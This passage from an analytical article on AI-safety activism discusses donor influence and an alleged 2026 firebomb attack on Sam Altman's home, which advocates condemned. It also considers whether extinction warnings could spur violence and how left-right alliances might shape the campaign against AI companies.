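Being open with members would not fully address Leicht's worry, which is about officials. A senator's aide may discount a parents' march after learning that donors worried about extinction organised it, even if every parent knew who was paying. It would help if the parents' group had existed before the donors arrived.

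### Violence

Prosecutors say a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026 and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. The firebomb set a gate on fire, but nobody was hurt. The man's writings called AI a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction", according to court filings described in WTOP News' *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

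Two days later someone fired a single shot from a car passing the house. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun, according to SFist's *Two Arrested In Shooting Near Sam Altman’s Home Following Separate Firebomb Attack* (2026). The two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect, and police gave no motive.

As of a July hearing, no court had decided why the man from Texas acted. He had pleaded not guilty to state charges including two counts of attempted murder. In May a judge refused to release him, citing his long preparation and the danger to the public, but said he might be seriously mentally ill, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. In July his lawyer said he was in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail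 at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that violence against anyone is "antithetical to everything we stand for".

The Center for AI Safety had already parted ways with Sherman over violent language. A little over two weeks after it hired him as director of public engagement, podcast clips surfaced in which he described burning down AI companies' labs as the "proper reaction" to their race. The center said such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want the work shut down.

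One person's remark became a problem for an organisation of researchers, which is the kind of damage Leicht expects from a movement. He cites research finding that radical groups sometimes help moderate ones, provided the public can tell them apart. He doubts the public could do so if both took money from the same donors.

Extinction warnings could plausibly contribute to violence. Someone who is certain that a few named people are about to kill everyone might decide that hurting them is the lesser evil. Even if an attacker were mentally ill, the warnings could still have influenced him, because people in psychosis can base their fears on things they have read.

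Transformer replies that decades of climate activism, including warnings about existential stakes, have not produced the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. It gives no figures. This is a fair answer to the claim that talk of extinction usually leads to violence, but it is less reassuring about rare cases. Climate change has millions of contributors and does its damage over many decades, so an attack on one oil executive would obviously not stop it. Warnings about AI often concern a handful of companies and a period of ten years or less.

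Even a tiny rate of violence matters when the audience is large. If one listener in 50 million attacked somebody, an audience of 200 million would include four attackers. One case is far too few to estimate the real rate or to separate the effect of the warnings from that of illness.

Anger can be dangerous even without a belief in extinction. After the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024, many young people online treated the suspect as a folk hero. Some social media users also cheered the attack on Altman's home, while people in AI safety quickly condemned it. We can't tell from such comments how many people approve of violence, but a campaign that joins the wider anger will have some of these users in its audience.

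Transformer suggests that political organising gives angry people a better outlet. That may be true for many of them, though the man accused of the attack had already found a peaceful campaign group. Organisers can still discourage violence by explaining why it would fail as well as why it is wrong. If someone burned down one executive's house, every other company would keep working, and officials would be less willing to meet anyone who gives the same warning.

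### Left and right

McCoy organises on the left, and Sanders is the best-known politician to have taken up the extinction argument. A reader of Transformer objected that a purely left-wing movement will not sway a right-wing administration. The reader thought populist conservatives would respond to extinction risk and to the prospect of living permanently on government payments if advocates described both in conservatives' own terms.

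The 2025 vote on state AI laws supports the idea that conservatives can be useful allies. Leicht credits Steve Bannon and Republican senator Marsha Blackburn with making the opposition visible in a Republican-controlled Senate. He considers PauseAI's part tiny by comparison.

It is harder to show that an alliance with one side drives the other away. President Trump supports the AI industry, so he might well have rejected Sanders's ban even if a Republican had proposed it. Officials also don't reliably follow party lines on data centres. Janet Mills, the Democratic governor of Maine, vetoed an 18-month pause in April, and Hochul, also a Democrat, later imposed a pause in New York.

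Voters who have not thought much about AI are probably the most likely to judge extinction risk by party. If all they know is that Sanders warns about it, Republicans may dismiss it and Democrats may accept it without considering the argument. This could become more common, since the parties already differ more in how worried they are about AI than they did in 2023.

AI safety advocates can't count on the left to welcome them. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good through quantitative reasoning, supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. A former Biden administration official said that Silicon Valley places effective altruists just to the right of the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

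People who disagree on other issues can more easily support a narrow demand together. Sanders and Bannon could both speak at the Pro-Human Assembly without settling their differences on taxes or immigration. A coalition that takes on every complaint about AI has many more disagreements to settle. Transformer found little cohesion among Hollywood writers striking over AI, communities protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about superintelligence. New York's bill would also require data centres to use 90% renewable energy by 2040. A Republican who is angry about his electricity costs might sign a petition against a data centre, but not one that includes that requirement.
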